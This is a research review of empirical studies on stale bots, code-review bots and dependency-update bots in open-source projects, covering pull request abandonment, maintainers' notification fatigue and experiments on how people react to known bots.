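Also, the bot acted on only 5.4% of the pull requests that the projects resolved, and some of these were merged anyway. Even if maintainers would otherwise have merged all the rest, this wouldn't come close to explaining a 24% shortfall in merges. The comparison is rough, because the 5.4% pools all the pull requests while the 24% comes from a model that averages over projects. Still, if the bot did cause most of the shortfall, it must have done so indirectly, for example by discouraging people who saw it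 close someone else's pull request.

The bot almost certainly caused the early rise in closures, because it is designed to close old pull requests. It plausibly also sped up the resolution of unmerged pull requests, since it limits how long they can sit untouched. It may well have contributed to the slower growth in contributors, given how many people say they resent it, but this result depends more than the others on the assumed trend.

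The choice of projects limits how far the results generalize. All 20 kept the bot for at least a year, so the sample leaves out any project that disliked the results and removed it sooner. All 20 were also large, and someone who maintains dozens of small projects in their spare time might save more time with a bot and have fewer contributors to lose.

### Code review bots had different effects

Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021) used the same method in *Quality Gatekeepers* to study 1,194 projects that had adopted a code review bot. Nearly all used Codecov or Coveralls, which comment on each pull request to report test coverage, the share of the code that the project's automated tests run. Merges rose by about 10% when projects adopted the bot and then grew slightly faster than before. The number of pull requests closed without merging fell by about 15% and kept falling.

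These results are easier to interpret than those for the stale bot because the model accounts for how many pull requests each project received that month. Projects therefore merged more pull requests for a given number submitted, whereas the fall in merges after projects adopted a stale bot might only reflect fewer submissions.

The researchers also report less conversation on merged pull requests, but the change was tiny. Comments rose by about 2% at adoption, then fell by about 0.2% a month relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, they would take most of a year to return to the level expected from that trend. Comments on pull requests closed without merging fell by about 2% at adoption, with no change in the trend afterwards.

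Whether adopting a code review bot changed the time to merge depends on how one reads the statistical model. In *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects*, an earlier version of the study with 1,466 projects, Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues found that merging took longer after adoption and that the delay kept growing. For the later version, they dropped 272 projects where the bot had become inactive. The growth in the delay was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that the time to merge doesn't change. But their model still shows a jump of about 29% at adoption, and in this method a jump persists unless a later change in trend cancels it out. The better reading is that merging became slower and stayed slower, perhaps because contributors had to write the tests that the bot reported missing.

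Wessel and colleagues then told 12 developers about the results and asked them to suggest reasons. Eight said the bot made the state of a contribution easier to see, and eight said it gave people more confidence in the process. One maintainer no longer had to keep writing the same request for tests because the bot did it. Another developer said people argue less with a bot than with a person who points out the same failure. These reasons are plausible, but the developers were explaining results they had just heard. When the researchers asked what they had seen in their own projects, eight had noticed less communication and only five had noticed more merges.

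Contributors get a coverage report while they are still interested in the work, and they can fix what is missing without waiting for anyone. A stale warning arrives after weeks of silence and contains nothing to fix. This could explain why merges rose after projects adopted coverage bots and fell below the trend after others adopted stale bots. However, the two studies cover such different projects that the contrast is only suggestive. AI agents can do either job, so their effect on a community may depend less on their capabilities than on whether they give people something useful to act on.

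Individual projects can also depart from the average, so a maintainer can't predict a bot's effect on one project from the average of a thousand others alone. Before the main study, Wessel and colleagues looked at two projects that used Codecov, the programming language Julia and the web framework CakePHP. CakePHP had a large increase in the number of comments on merged pull requests after adoption.

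Other before-and-after studies had mixed results. *A Network Perspective on the Influence of Code Review Bots* (2023) describes early research on about 350 popular projects, which found no significant change in comments, commits or the time to close pull requests after bots arrived. *How Do Software Developers Use GitHub Actions to Automate Their Workflows?* (2021) used the same regression on 926 projects that had adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's general automation tool, but covered only six months before and after adoption. Wessel and colleagues report that it found an increase in rejected pull requests. A later study of the same tool found fewer rejected pull requests and fewer merged ones, according to Khatoonabadi and colleagues. People use GitHub Actions for everything from running tests to greeting newcomers, so it is unsurprising that its average effect varies between studies.

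### Later studies and the lack of research on issues

Nobody seems to have repeated the 20-project study with a comparison group. The closest follow-up is *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, which covered 19 of the same projects and identified 7,042 contributors who had had a pull request marked as stale. Only 39.56% of them submitted another pull request to the same project, and only about 21% of reviewers reviewed any of the next ten pull requests from a contributor whose work had stalled.

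Many people contribute to a project only once even when everything goes well, so the bot may not explain these figures. The study doesn't report how many contributors came back after a pull request that never stalled, so there is nothing to compare the 39.56% with. The differences between projects suggest that the kind of contributor matters a great deal. At Wikia, where 217 people had submitted about 18,000 pull requests by 2021, 79% returned. At Helm Charts, where almost 5,000 people had submitted about the same number, only 25% did. Most people at Helm Charts probably came to make one or two changes and had no reason to return. gRPC, a framework that lets programs call one another over a network, is one exception to the pattern. It had fewer contributors than Helm Charts, but only 21% came back.

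Shi and Gong (2026), in *When Bots Join the Team*, reached more favourable conclusions about bots in general. They followed 2,991 projects for two years before and two years after each adopted its first bot. After adoption, the same people worked together more often, and contributors less often got into cycles of overwriting each other's work. The changes came around the time of adoption rather than gradually, which makes it less likely that they happened simply because the projects were maturing. But this study has no comparison group either, and Shi and Gong don't claim that the bots caused the changes. The study also combines many kinds of bots, so it can't show what a stale bot does.

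Repeated collaboration could increase even as growth in contributors slows. If fewer occasional contributors take part, regulars make up a larger share of contributors and encounter each other more often. A project could then look more cohesive because it had become harder for outsiders to join. Researchers would need to follow newcomers and regulars separately to tell whether this had happened.

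The largest gap in the evidence is how stale bots affect issues. Of the 765 projects in the configuration study, 746 used the stale bot on issues, but the 20-project study and its follow-up cover only pull requests. Their results may not apply to issues, because the author of a pull request usually wants a decision, while many issues also serve as a record for other users.

In *GitHub issues being closed as "stale" after a period of inactivity*, a thread on the forum of the web framework Ruby on Rails, a user complained that the project closed issues after three months of inactivity, even when someone else had reproduced the bug. Like other critics of stale bots, the user expected this to lead to duplicate reports. Researchers could use GitHub's records to test this by counting duplicate and reopened reports before and after projects adopted a stale bot, and comparing them with the counts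 in similar projects that never adopted one.

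## Why contributors abandon pull requests

The before-and-after studies measured what happened once projects had a stale bot, but didn't examine why pull requests had gone quiet. In three other studies, researchers looked for the reasons by reading the discussions or asking the people involved. The reasons matter for judging the bot, because closing an inactive pull request does little harm if the contributor has lost interest, but a good deal more if they are still waiting for an answer.

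### Which pull requests go unfinished

Khatoonabadi and colleagues studied abandonment in ten popular projects with very long pull request histories, including Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, and the programming languages Rust and Swift. They collected 265,325 pull requests from contributors outside the core development teams. Because GitHub doesn't record abandonment, they set aside every pull request that maintainers had merged or that the contributor had updated in the previous six months, then searched the comments on the rest for phrases such as "stale", "any update" and "no response". They classified 4,450 pull requests, or 1.7% of the total, as abandoned. They checked 100 of these by hand and found that seven had been rejected, not abandoned.

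The true share is probably higher, because a pull request can be abandoned without anyone writing one of the phrases. The measured share ranged from 0.1% in Homebrew Cask, a package collection, to 6.0% in Kubernetes. Part of that gap may reflect how often each project's maintainers and bots use such phrases.

Contributors who abandoned a pull request tended to be less experienced. In all ten projects, they had previously submitted fewer pull requests, and maintainers had accepted a smaller share of those. The abandoned changes were often more complex, with more commits in six projects and more changed lines in three. Their reviews were also longer, with more participants and comments in all ten.

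The researchers then trained a model for each project to predict abandonment. The number of comments from people other than the contributor was the best predictor by a wide margin. In most projects, the predicted risk rose once there were more than three such comments. In almost every project, complete newcomers were the most likely to abandon their work.

Part of the link between abandonment and long reviews comes from how the study defined abandonment. A pull request could count as abandoned only if somebody had posted a comment containing one of the phrases the study searched for, whereas one that a maintainer merged or rejected needed no comments. A stale bot's warning is a comment containing the word "stale", so it could both mark a pull request as abandoned and lengthen its discussion. Nobody has checked how much of the link would remain under a definition that didn't depend on comments.

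The wait for a first response was one of the weakest predictors of abandonment. Slow maintainers may still be partly responsible, because a contributor can also wait later for an answer to a question, a second review or the merge. The researchers found all of these delays in the discussions they read.

### Two rankings of the reasons

Khatoonabadi and colleagues randomly selected 354 of the abandoned pull requests and had at least two people read each one. Most contributors had left without explanation, so the readers inferred the most likely reasons from the discussion. They could assign more than one reason to a pull request.

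| Probable reason for abandonment | Share of the 354 |
|---|---|
| Difficulty addressing maintainers' comments | 45.8% |
| No timely review from maintainers | 22.6% |
| Difficulty fixing failed automated tests | 20.9% |
| Difficulty resolving merge problems, such as conflicts with newer code | 14.1% |
| No timely answer to the contributor's question | 9.3% |
| Reviewers approved the change but nobody merged it | 6.5% |
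| Maintainers couldn't agree | 4.5% |
| Someone had duplicated the work or made it unnecessary | 3.1% |
| Difficulty meeting project requirements, such as a licence agreement | 1.4% |
| The change depended on other unfinished work | 1.4% |

The researchers rank contributors' own obstacles first among the reasons for abandoning pull requests and delays or disagreements among maintainers second, but the two are hard to separate. They count merge conflicts as a contributor's difficulty, although conflicts typically arise when maintainers take so long to review a change that the surrounding code has changed. One contributor was willing to keep updating a pull request, but "not without some indication that it will eventually be merged". The largest category also mixes people who couldn't make a requested change with people who no longer cared to. One contributor in that category "had no time and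 will" to continue.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Are You Still Working on This?*, gave more prominence to maintainers who don't respond and contributors who lack time. Khatoonabadi and colleagues, summarizing the study, also mention lack of interest. Li, Yu and colleagues read 321 abandoned pull requests from five projects, identified 12 reasons, and surveyed 710 developers from 100 projects to find out how common each reason was.

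The two studies often describe the same events differently. Suppose a maintainer takes four months to ask for a correction, and the contributor, who has started a new job by then, never makes it. Someone reading the discussion would see an unanswered request and classify it as difficulty addressing comments. When surveyed, the contributor would be more likely to mention the new job or the four-month wait. Readers can't detect a lack of time unless somebody writes about it, but researchers can ask about it in a survey.

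Most of the 710 developers surveyed were contributors. According to *Toward Linking Declined Proposals and Source Code* (Nakashima, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 619 were contributors and 91 were integrators, the people who decide whether to merge. Contributors know their own motives best, but they may recall a maintainer's silence more easily than a requested change they couldn't make.

Khatoonabadi and colleagues' survey of core developers can't balance this with the maintainers' view, because only 16 of the 250 developers they emailed replied. The researchers also showed developers the findings first and asked for comments, not for independent estimates of how common each reason was.

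The two studies also covered mostly different projects, with only Kubernetes and Rust among both the five whose pull requests Li and colleagues read and the ten in the other study. One of the 16 maintainers said new developers on their team needed a few weeks to get a first change accepted, even with constant help from colleagues. A volunteer without that help will often get stuck on comments and failed tests, so these two problems should rank high among the reasons for abandonment in very large projects with demanding standards. A survey covering 100 projects would presumably include some that were less strict but slower to respond.

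### Who had to act next

*Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* bears most directly on stale bots because it examines pull requests that a stale bot had already marked. The researchers collected 14,234 of these from 19 projects. Three experienced developers then recorded why work had stopped in random samples of the conversations, which comprised 1,500 threads of general comments and 1,452 threads of comments on particular lines of code. The researchers used these reasons to work out who had to act next.

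| Who or what had to act next | General comments | Comments on lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer or maintainer | 32.9% | 20.2% |
| Author | 20.3% | 21.4% |
| Both | 35.1% | 36.0% |
| Technical or outside cause | 11.8% | 22.5% |

The "both" row for general comments understates how often reviewers delayed pull requests. About half of that row, 17.8% of all general threads, is pull requests with little or no exchange between author and reviewer. If nobody has reviewed a finished change, the reviewer has to act next. But the study also assigns to reviewers the 2.2% of threads in which they had asked for changes, although those were waiting for the author. Moving both groups would leave about 48% of general threads waiting for a reviewer and 22% for the author.

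The picture is more even in comments on lines of code, partly because these exist only where someone has begun reviewing the code. Even so, in 14.4% of these threads the participants had apparently settled the substantive issues and were waiting only for final approval.

More than three quarters of the stalled pull requests that the researchers could classify by type added features or fixed problems. But the researchers didn't classify the pull requests that never stalled, so these types may be just as common among those.

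### Whether silence means lost interest

Using an inactivity timer to clear abandoned work makes sense if silence usually means the contributor has lost interest. Most of the pull request discussions in *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* contain no evidence of that. The closest sign was a contributor never answering a reviewer, which happened in 15.4% of the general threads, and some of those contributors may have been busy or stuck. In 14.9% of the general threads, the reviewer hadn't answered the contributor.

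A single comment in response to the bot's warning keeps the pull request open, so ignoring the warning is better evidence of lost interest than the silence before it. But when a maintainer owes the reply, the warning goes to the wrong person. Someone who has already waited for months may also take the warning as the project's answer and give up. None of the three studies measured how many people ignored a warning while they still wanted their change merged.

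The operating system Alpine Linux is an example of how a timer can close work that its contributors still want. In February 2019, Bell (2019) wrote to a project mailing list about a pull request that had received no response. Many others seemed to be waiting too, and Bell offered to help. Someone replied that Alpine didn't take contributions through pull requests and that Bell should send the change to a mailing list instead.

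The project was nevertheless running a stale bot on its pull requests. The next month, a change to the bot's settings (Landmeter, 2019, *github*) cut the period before a warning from 180 days to 60, though it lengthened the period between warning and closure from 7 days to 14. In the new warning, the project told people to leave a comment, mention the package's maintainer or look for someone in a chat channel if they were still waiting for a developer. So the project knew that it might be causing the delay, but it left contributors to follow up with the developers. The settings exempted only one label, "S-WIP", presumably short for "work in progress", which could protect a change its contributor was still writing but not a finished one awaiting review.

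Three months later, Alpine Linux's *List of PRs wrongly close by stale bot* (2019) linked to 13 pull requests that the bot had closed although their submitters had done their part and were waiting for developers. The compiler chose the examples, so the list doesn't show what share of the bot's closures were mistakes of this kind, but it does show that the problem affected more than an occasional contributor.

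Alpine was still using the stale bot in October 2019, when Tempel (2019), in *RFC*, proposed that the project stop taking pull requests on GitHub. Contributions were arriving through GitHub, the project's own GitLab site and a mailing list, and developers had to check all three to see whether somebody had already submitted a change. Developers dividing their attention this way could easily leave pull requests unanswered, even when contributors were still interested.

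Projects can design a timer that allows for the fact that code owners owe the next reply more often than submitters do. One maintainer in Khatoonabadi and colleagues' survey described a rule-based bot that reminds the code's owners after a week and warns the submitter only a couple of weeks later. Another maintainer thought contributors needed to be told clearly whether the project wanted their change and what was wrong with it, and said that "closer-bots" couldn't do this and might make matters worse.

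*Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* recommends labels that show what each pull request is waiting for, such as its author, a reviewer or a repair to the automated tests. A language model could help keep these labels accurate, but its answers would need checking. Even the study's coders, who each had at least six years' experience, sometimes disagreed about why work had stopped. Their agreement score was 0.74, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A short stale-bot timer is easiest to defend when the pull request is clearly waiting for its author, for example when an AI agent's operator has stopped answering reviewers.

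### Unfinished work, lost contributors and shrinking communities

An unfinished pull request, a contributor who never returns and a shrinking community can each occur without the other two, and different studies measure them. People who argue about stale bots often treat all three as the same harm.

Two studies, one by Khatoonabadi and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, examine pull requests that contributors leave unfinished. Abandoning a pull request doesn't mean leaving the project. Whether a contributor had abandoned earlier work was among the weakest predictors of abandonment, which suggests that people who drop one change aren't especially likely to drop the next.

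Someone else could also finish the change. Most contributors in Li and colleagues' survey said they were willing to take over other people's abandoned pull requests, yet about two-thirds of the integrators closed them. Willingness is easy to express in a survey, and Khatoonabadi and colleagues rarely saw anyone take over abandoned work. But a project could mark such pull requests as available before closing them, which would take little effort and show whether contributors follow through.

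*Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* reports that about 40% of contributors came back after a stalled pull request. The study has no comparison group, and its return rate probably makes the losses look worse than they were. People whose pull requests stalled shortly before the researchers collected the data had less time to come back. The study also counts as lost anyone who stopped submitting code but kept reporting bugs or helping other users.

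Only the 20-project stale bot study by Khatoonabadi and colleagues measured community size, by comparing the number of active contributors before and after projects adopted the bot. That number depends on arrivals as well as departures. If 60 of a project's 100 contributors leave after a stalled pull request and 80 new ones arrive, the project grows to 120. A project can also shrink without anyone abandoning a pull request, if regulars leave after finishing their last change and too few newcomers replace them.

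## What the records of dependency bots show about maintainers' attention

Dependency bots send thousands of projects the same kind of small update, so researchers can track how maintainers handle a steady supply of seldom urgent requests. These records show more about maintainers' attention than a pull request that goes quiet because a maintainer hasn't replied, where the discussion rarely shows how that maintainer chose what to look at instead.

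### Two unmerged requests for each merged one

*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 7,470 JavaScript projects. Greenkeeper sent pull requests to 2,578 of them. Another 3,619 displayed a badge, a small image on the project's front page that turns red when its packages are out of date. The remaining 1,273 used neither. Projects with Greenkeeper updated their packages 1.6 times as often as projects with neither, and projects with a badge did so 1.4 times as often.

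Yet maintainers merged only 32% of Greenkeeper's pull requests.

Both results can be true because the bot sends so many pull requests. Suppose a project would make 10 updates a year without Greenkeeper and makes 16 with it. If all 16 come from the bot and 32% of its pull requests are merged, the maintainer has 50 to look at for six extra updates, although the bot also saves the work of finding and preparing the other ten.

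The bot may not have caused all six. Maintainers who install Greenkeeper probably care more than most about keeping packages current, as Mirhosseini and Parnin acknowledge. The badge projects are a better comparison, because their maintainers had also chosen a tool for this purpose. Projects with Greenkeeper updated only about 14% more often than those with a badge, which sends no notifications. They were faster, though, averaging 85 days between updates compared with 113 for the badge projects.

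### Update suspicion and notification fatigue

Mirhosseini and Parnin proposed two reasons why maintainers leave so many of these requests unmerged. The first, which later researchers call "update suspicion", is that after an update breaks something, the maintainer distrusts the next one, however harmless it is. One developer who had experienced this asked, "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?"

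Automated tests are of limited help, because an update can break a feature they don't cover. Another developer updated a package for sending email, found that the new version no longer included settings for Gmail and other services, and settled for an older version that still had them. Maintainers merged 32% of Greenkeeper's requests when automated tests had run and 27% when none had. Suspicion of the updates also had some basis, since 24% of the test runs failed.

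Projects with Greenkeeper also reversed more updates, typically within two or three days. They made 136,459 upgrades and 22,063 downgrades, or about one downgrade for every six upgrades. Mirhosseini and Parnin infer that the new versions had broken people's code. That probably explains many of the downgrades, but the study also counted a downgrade whenever a project narrowed the range of versions it accepted, which a cautious maintainer might do before anything breaks.

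The second reason is notification fatigue from the number of pull requests. Package authors sometimes publish several releases in quick succession to fix small mistakes. One author released several versions of a popular package within minutes, one of them to remove a stray comma. Each release can trigger a pull request in every project that uses the package, so maintainers may get three to five at once. Maintainers who can't keep up may ignore them all, including the few that matter.

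A pull request may go unmerged because a suspicious maintainer read it and decided against it, or because a tired one never opened it. We can't tell which reason is more common from the merge rate or from the survey that accompanied the study. The researchers had approached only seven of the survey's 62 respondents as Greenkeeper users, and the rest answered general questions about updating packages. Knowing the reason would help determine whether maintainers need better evidence that updates are safe, to address suspicion, or fewer requests, to reduce fatigue.

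According to Neighbourhoodie (2025), the company behind the Greenkeeper bot, some early users found the number of pull requests off-putting, so within weeks the company tried to send fewer by letting projects accept a range of versions. Greenkeeper then tested new releases within that range in the background and opened an issue only when the project's tests failed.

### Greenkeeper's false alarms

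These issues became a burden themselves. In *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues (2023) collected 93,196 of them from 9,632 projects and found that Greenkeeper had opened about half of the issues within individual projects, counting from its first issue in each. Its share of all issues across the projects' full histories was lower, at 14%, because that count includes the years before the bot arrived and gives more weight to busy projects with many human reports.

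Greenkeeper also wrote 96.8% of the comments on its own issues, adding another whenever the package released a new version. Developers commented on only 9.3% of these issues, compared with 74.6% of other issues. Projects still closed 82.3% of Greenkeeper's issues and 79.8% of the rest. Rombaut and colleagues take this as a sign that developers were responsive, but their figure includes closures by other bots, so a stale bot may have closed some issues that nobody had read.

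In one in five comments, developers called the issue a false alarm, but probably more than half of all the issues were. After opening an issue, Greenkeeper usually restored the package's previous version and ran the tests again. If the new version had caused the failure, the tests should then have passed. They still failed in 51,720 cases, or 55% of all the issues. The researchers examined 381 of these failures and found causes such as style errors in the project's own code, missing files and invalid login details. Such false alarms can cause both suspicion and fatigue, because a maintainer who investigates a few has good reason to ignore the next one.

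### What happens to unmerged security updates

Security updates are more urgent than other updates because ignoring one leaves a known weakness in place. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) examined 13,003 security pull requests that Dependabot had sent to 2,904 JavaScript projects and that were no longer open. Maintainers had merged 65% of them, typically within a day. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 32% for Greenkeeper, which counts open requests as unmerged. Counting the 2,240 security requests that were still open in the same way lowers Dependabot's rate to 56%.

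The researchers then looked for the reasons why projects hadn't merged the rest.

| Why the project didn't merge the security update | Share of unmerged requests |
|---|---|
| Another request with a newer version replaced it | 50.8% |
| Someone had already updated the package | 30.1% |
| The project no longer used the package | 6.6% |
| Another package's requirements prevented the update | 6.4% |
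| Automated tests failed | 3.2% |
| Dependabot had made an error | 1.4% |
| The request broke project rules, such as a licence agreement | 1.1% |
| Unknown | 0.4% |

Few of these are refusals. In the second row, the project still got the fix, perhaps because the bot had pointed it out. Together with the merged requests, those cases mean that about 76% of the requests ended with the project using the safer version.

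The first row is harder to interpret. Dependabot replaces a pull request only if a newer version comes out before anyone merges it, so a replaced request is a sign of delay but doesn't show that a maintainer objected to the update.

Projects' habits predicted quick merges better than the content of the updates did. Maintainers merged faster in projects that had accepted a larger share of earlier security pull requests, had recently been more active, or had enabled automatic merging. The severity of the vulnerability and the size of the version change made no clear difference. Many maintainers apparently handled these pull requests by routine instead of weighing each one, which saves attention but means that an urgent fix may wait as long as a trivial one.

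### Bots' pull requests compared with people's

Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues (2021), in *Bots Don’t Mind Waiting, Do They?*, made a much larger comparison, using 20.6 million pull requests that people and bots had opened on GitHub between January 2019 and May 2020. About a third came from bots. Projects merged 72.53% of people's pull requests but only 37.38% of bots'. Among the requests that a human merged, those from bots had waited 10.1 hours on average and those from people 14 minutes. The first human response took 12.3 hours for bots' requests and 13 minutes for people's.

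The differences in waiting time between the two groups were small compared with the variation within each group. Their effect sizes were 0.13 and 0.06, and researchers conventionally call even 0.2 small. An average of 14 minutes also suggests that many people were merging their own changes or had a colleague ready to do it, so a stranger who sends a change to a busy volunteer project can't expect such a short wait.

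The large gap in merge rates may have causes other than maintainers' prejudice against bots. Wyrich and colleagues point out that most of the bots' requests updated packages, while people's were more varied and may have been more urgent. Bots also close their own requests when these become obsolete.

Suppose a package releases three versions in two weeks. Dependabot opens a pull request for each version, closing the previous request each time, and the maintainer merges the third. The bot's merge rate is 33%, although the maintainer refused nothing and the project is up to date. A person could have revised a single pull request and had a merge rate of 100%. Excluding requests that the bot replaced with newer ones raises the merge rate in Alfadel and colleagues' data from 65% to 79%.

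Bots' pull requests may also fare worse because bots can't press anyone for a review. Wyrich and colleagues had earlier given a student team a bot that proposed tidier code. The students found it useful, but few felt responsible for its pull requests, and some stayed open for weeks. Team members could persuade a colleague to review theirs. Only experiments that present the same work under different names can separate prejudice from these other explanations, and the same caution applies to the merge rates of AI agents.

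### Why projects reconfigure or drop Dependabot

*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied Dependabot in 1,823 active projects. Maintainers merged 70% of its 502,752 routine updates, half of those within about four hours. That merge rate is more than double Greenkeeper's, but the study included only projects that had merged at least ten of Dependabot's pull requests, so the rate applies to projects that already use the bot.

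The bot probably helped these projects stay current. In 613 of them, packages were on average 49 days behind the latest release when the project adopted Dependabot and 25 days behind three months later. Many maintainers were already catching up, since the average had fallen from 74 days in the three months before adoption. But the median fell mainly after adoption, from 14 days to under 4.

Even in these projects, many maintainers came to want fewer requests. In 776 projects (43%), they changed at least one setting that affects the number of requests, and in 336 they made the bot check for updates less often. Dependabot also limits how many requests it can have open at once. When maintainers changed this limit more than 90 days after adoption, they lowered it in 62.5% of cases. One developer allowed only a single open request at a time.

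In the accompanying survey, 31% of the 131 developers who responded agreed that Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle, and 47% disagreed. Some explained that whether this happens depends on how many packages a project uses and how often they change. Settings that suit a small project can therefore produce too many pull requests in a large one.

Maintainers of 206 projects (11.3%) had removed Dependabot. They recorded why in only 27 of these projects. In nine, they mentioned too many notifications, in seven, being unable to group updates, and in seven, problems with the software they used to install packages. In three, they complained that the bot's requests used up their allowance for running automated tests.

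In most of the 206, maintainers still wanted automatic updates. They switched to other automation in 141, and in 122 of those they chose Renovate, which could group updates and merge them automatically. In *Painless Dependency Upgrades with Renovate App*, Bahmutov explains why automation appeals to someone with more than 400 packages to maintain: the number of outdated dependencies keeps growing, while "my time is pretty much constant".

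### Delaying updates with the cooldown setting

In July 2025, Dependabot gained a "cooldown" setting, which makes it wait a chosen number of days after a release before opening a pull request. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 of GitHub's most popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 of them (9%) had adopted the setting by the end of April 2026. The most common delay was seven days. A few projects later lengthened their general delay, and none shortened it. Three projects run by Homebrew removed the setting temporarily while their maintainers investigated why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests, but no project removed it permanently.

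This is good evidence that projects adjust a bot they intend to keep, but weaker evidence that they were tired of it. GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) recommended the setting partly to teams that wanted to avoid "patch-level noise". Yet of the 92 adoptions whose motives Tanaka and colleagues could identify, 83 involved security and only six were purely about easier maintenance, such as having fewer requests to handle. Attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a new release of a popular package. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that others usually catch it within hours, so a project that waits a few days is less likely to install it. In 43 cases, maintainers added the setting after a security-checking tool warned them that it was missing.

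Workload may still have influenced adoption, even though people didn't mention it. The adopting projects received a median of 54 Dependabot pull requests during the study, compared with 19 for the others. The association remained after the researchers controlled for differences such as the number of contributors.

A few months later, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a default three-day wait for routine updates. Projects can change the wait, and security updates still arrive immediately. The new default probably affects many more projects than the optional setting did, since 91% of the projects in the study had never used that setting.

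### What made these bots tolerable

No study has tested the features of dependency bots one at a time, so we have to infer what made the bots tolerable from what maintainers asked for, changed and kept. Their narrow task seems to have helped a great deal. A dependency bot's pull request usually changes only a version number, so a maintainer knows what it is for before opening it. About three quarters of the developers in He and colleagues' survey agreed that Dependabot's pull requests took little work to review and merge. An AI agent's pull request can change anything in a project, so a maintainer can't count on knowing what it is for in advance.

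Maintainers also need a way to check the result. Many of those surveyed merged an update quickly if the tests passed and otherwise made the change by hand. Six said that Dependabot worked well only in projects with good tests. Dependabot also had a score, meant to reduce suspicion, that showed how often the same update had passed other projects' tests, but only 3.4% of its pull requests had one. Maintainers merged 80% of the requests with a perfect score and 30% of those with a score below 80%. They may have trusted the score, or the low-scoring updates may have failed their own tests too.

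Limits on the number of requests address fatigue more directly. According to GitHub's *dependabot pull requests*, Dependabot opens at most five pull requests for routine updates at first, and opens more as maintainers deal with those. When Greenkeeper closed in 2020, its farewell notice recommended a successor that also capped open requests "to avoid being too noisy". A cap stops a bot from continuing to open requests faster than maintainers can handle them, which matters even more with faster AI agents.

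Developers in He and colleagues' survey most often requested a feature that groups several updates into one pull request, which Dependabot now offers. Grouping reduces notifications, but one bad update can hold up the rest, so some developers wanted the bot to combine only safe updates. Nineteen wanted it to merge updates automatically under certain conditions, which would require even less attention but could let in a malicious release without anyone looking at it.

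Finally, the project controlled whether the bot ran at all. According to Greenkeeper's documentation, the bot normally began watching a project's packages only after someone on the project had merged its first pull request. Maintainers can stop Dependabot's routine updates by deleting a settings file. They cannot turn off strangers' AI agents this way, and a cap on each sender's open pull requests still lets the total grow with the number of senders.

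## Experiments on whether people treat a known bot differently

Maintainers merge a smaller share of bots' pull requests than of people's. To find out how much of the gap comes from the name on the request, researchers have to present the same work under a bot's name and under a person's. Some of the best-known studies of bots' identities don't do this, so they provide weaker evidence about prejudice than people often assume.

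### Field trials with real bots

For *Among the Machines* (2016), Murgia, Janssens and colleagues built a bot that answered questions about error messages from git, the version-control program that GitHub is built around. They ran it on Stack Overflow, a site where developers answer each other's questions. In one run the bot posed as a human user, and in a later run the researchers disclosed that it was a machine. The reactions were quite different. Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues (2020), in *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot*, report that people rated the supposed human's answers more positively.

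The two runs took place at different times, so the bot presumably answered different questions from different people, which could account for some of the difference. Randomly assigning each answer to a human or a bot account would have solved this problem. The setting may also have mattered. Wyrich and colleagues suggest that Stack Overflow users expected to deal only with people and reacted badly to the surprise. Developers on GitHub, where bots are common, have less reason to be surprised.

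Brown and Parnin (2019) had a bot send 52 pull requests to open-source projects, which merged two and later reverted both, according to Erlenhov and colleagues. Erlenhov and colleagues take this as confirmation that developers are sceptical of bots, but all 52 requests came from the bot, so the study can't show how the same proposals would have fared under a person's name. The merge rate was also far below the 37% that Wyrich and colleagues found for bots' pull requests across GitHub. Most of those maintainers presumably also knew the requests came from a bot, so the label alone is unlikely to explain such a low rate. The content of the proposals probably mattered, and so did the bot's arriving uninvited, unlike most dependency bots.

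The developers of Repairnator, a bot that writes patches for bugs, submitted its pull requests under a human profile for a while to improve their chances of being merged. They expected maintainers to accept fewer patches from a declared bot, but they didn't test this by submitting matching patches under a bot's name. Maintainers might have merged the same patches from a declared bot. Erlenhov and colleagues call such camouflage understandable but potentially harmful, and some developers in the interview studies also objected to it.

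### An invited bot in a student team

Wyrich and colleagues' trial of a refactoring bot had the opposite result to the Stack Overflow trial. Refactoring means tidying code without changing what it does, for example by deleting an unused variable. The bot ran for 41 days in a software project with 11 undergraduates, who knew it was a bot. The students accepted ten of its 14 pull requests and rejected none. The other four were still open at the end, two of them because the team kept them as reminders of a real defect the bot had accidentally exposed.

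The researchers interviewed nine of the students at the end. The students said that, in general, it made no difference whether a pull request came from a bot or a person. But they also said they reviewed the bot's changes mainly for logical errors, because the bot couldn't know what the code was for. How closely they looked also depended on their experience with the contributor, which they said was equally true for human teammates.

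This is a much easier test for a bot than Brown and Parnin's. The students had agreed to have the bot, its changes were simple, and they saw enough of its work to learn what to expect. None of this is true for a maintainer who gets a large change from a stranger's AI agent. The students also had little professional experience, and may have been polite about the bot to the researchers who had supplied it. Most importantly, the researchers never presented the same change under a student's name, so the claim that identity made no difference is based on what the students said.

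The students did recognize that if a familiar bot made simple suggestions for long enough, they might trust it too much to review a riskier one properly. Reviewers can therefore put too much trust in a good record when a contributor moves on to harder work, as AI agents are now doing.

### Initiative and tone

Ghorbani and colleagues surveyed 56 people, using invented scenarios adapted from real GitHub discussions to compare known bots with each other. Overall, respondents preferred friendly bots that wait to be asked.

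Respondents who used GitHub more often were more open to a bot that acted unprompted. The 20 who used it more than once a month chose the unprompted bot 19 times and the one that waited 18 times, while the other 36 chose the unprompted bot 15 times and the one that waited 44 times. Ghorbani and colleagues call autonomy "an acquired taste", but they compared different people at a single time, so they can't show that anyone's taste changed. People who are comfortable with automation may be more likely to use GitHub often. Familiarity with bots had no detectable effect on the choice, but so few respondents had dealt with bots that the survey could easily have missed an effect.

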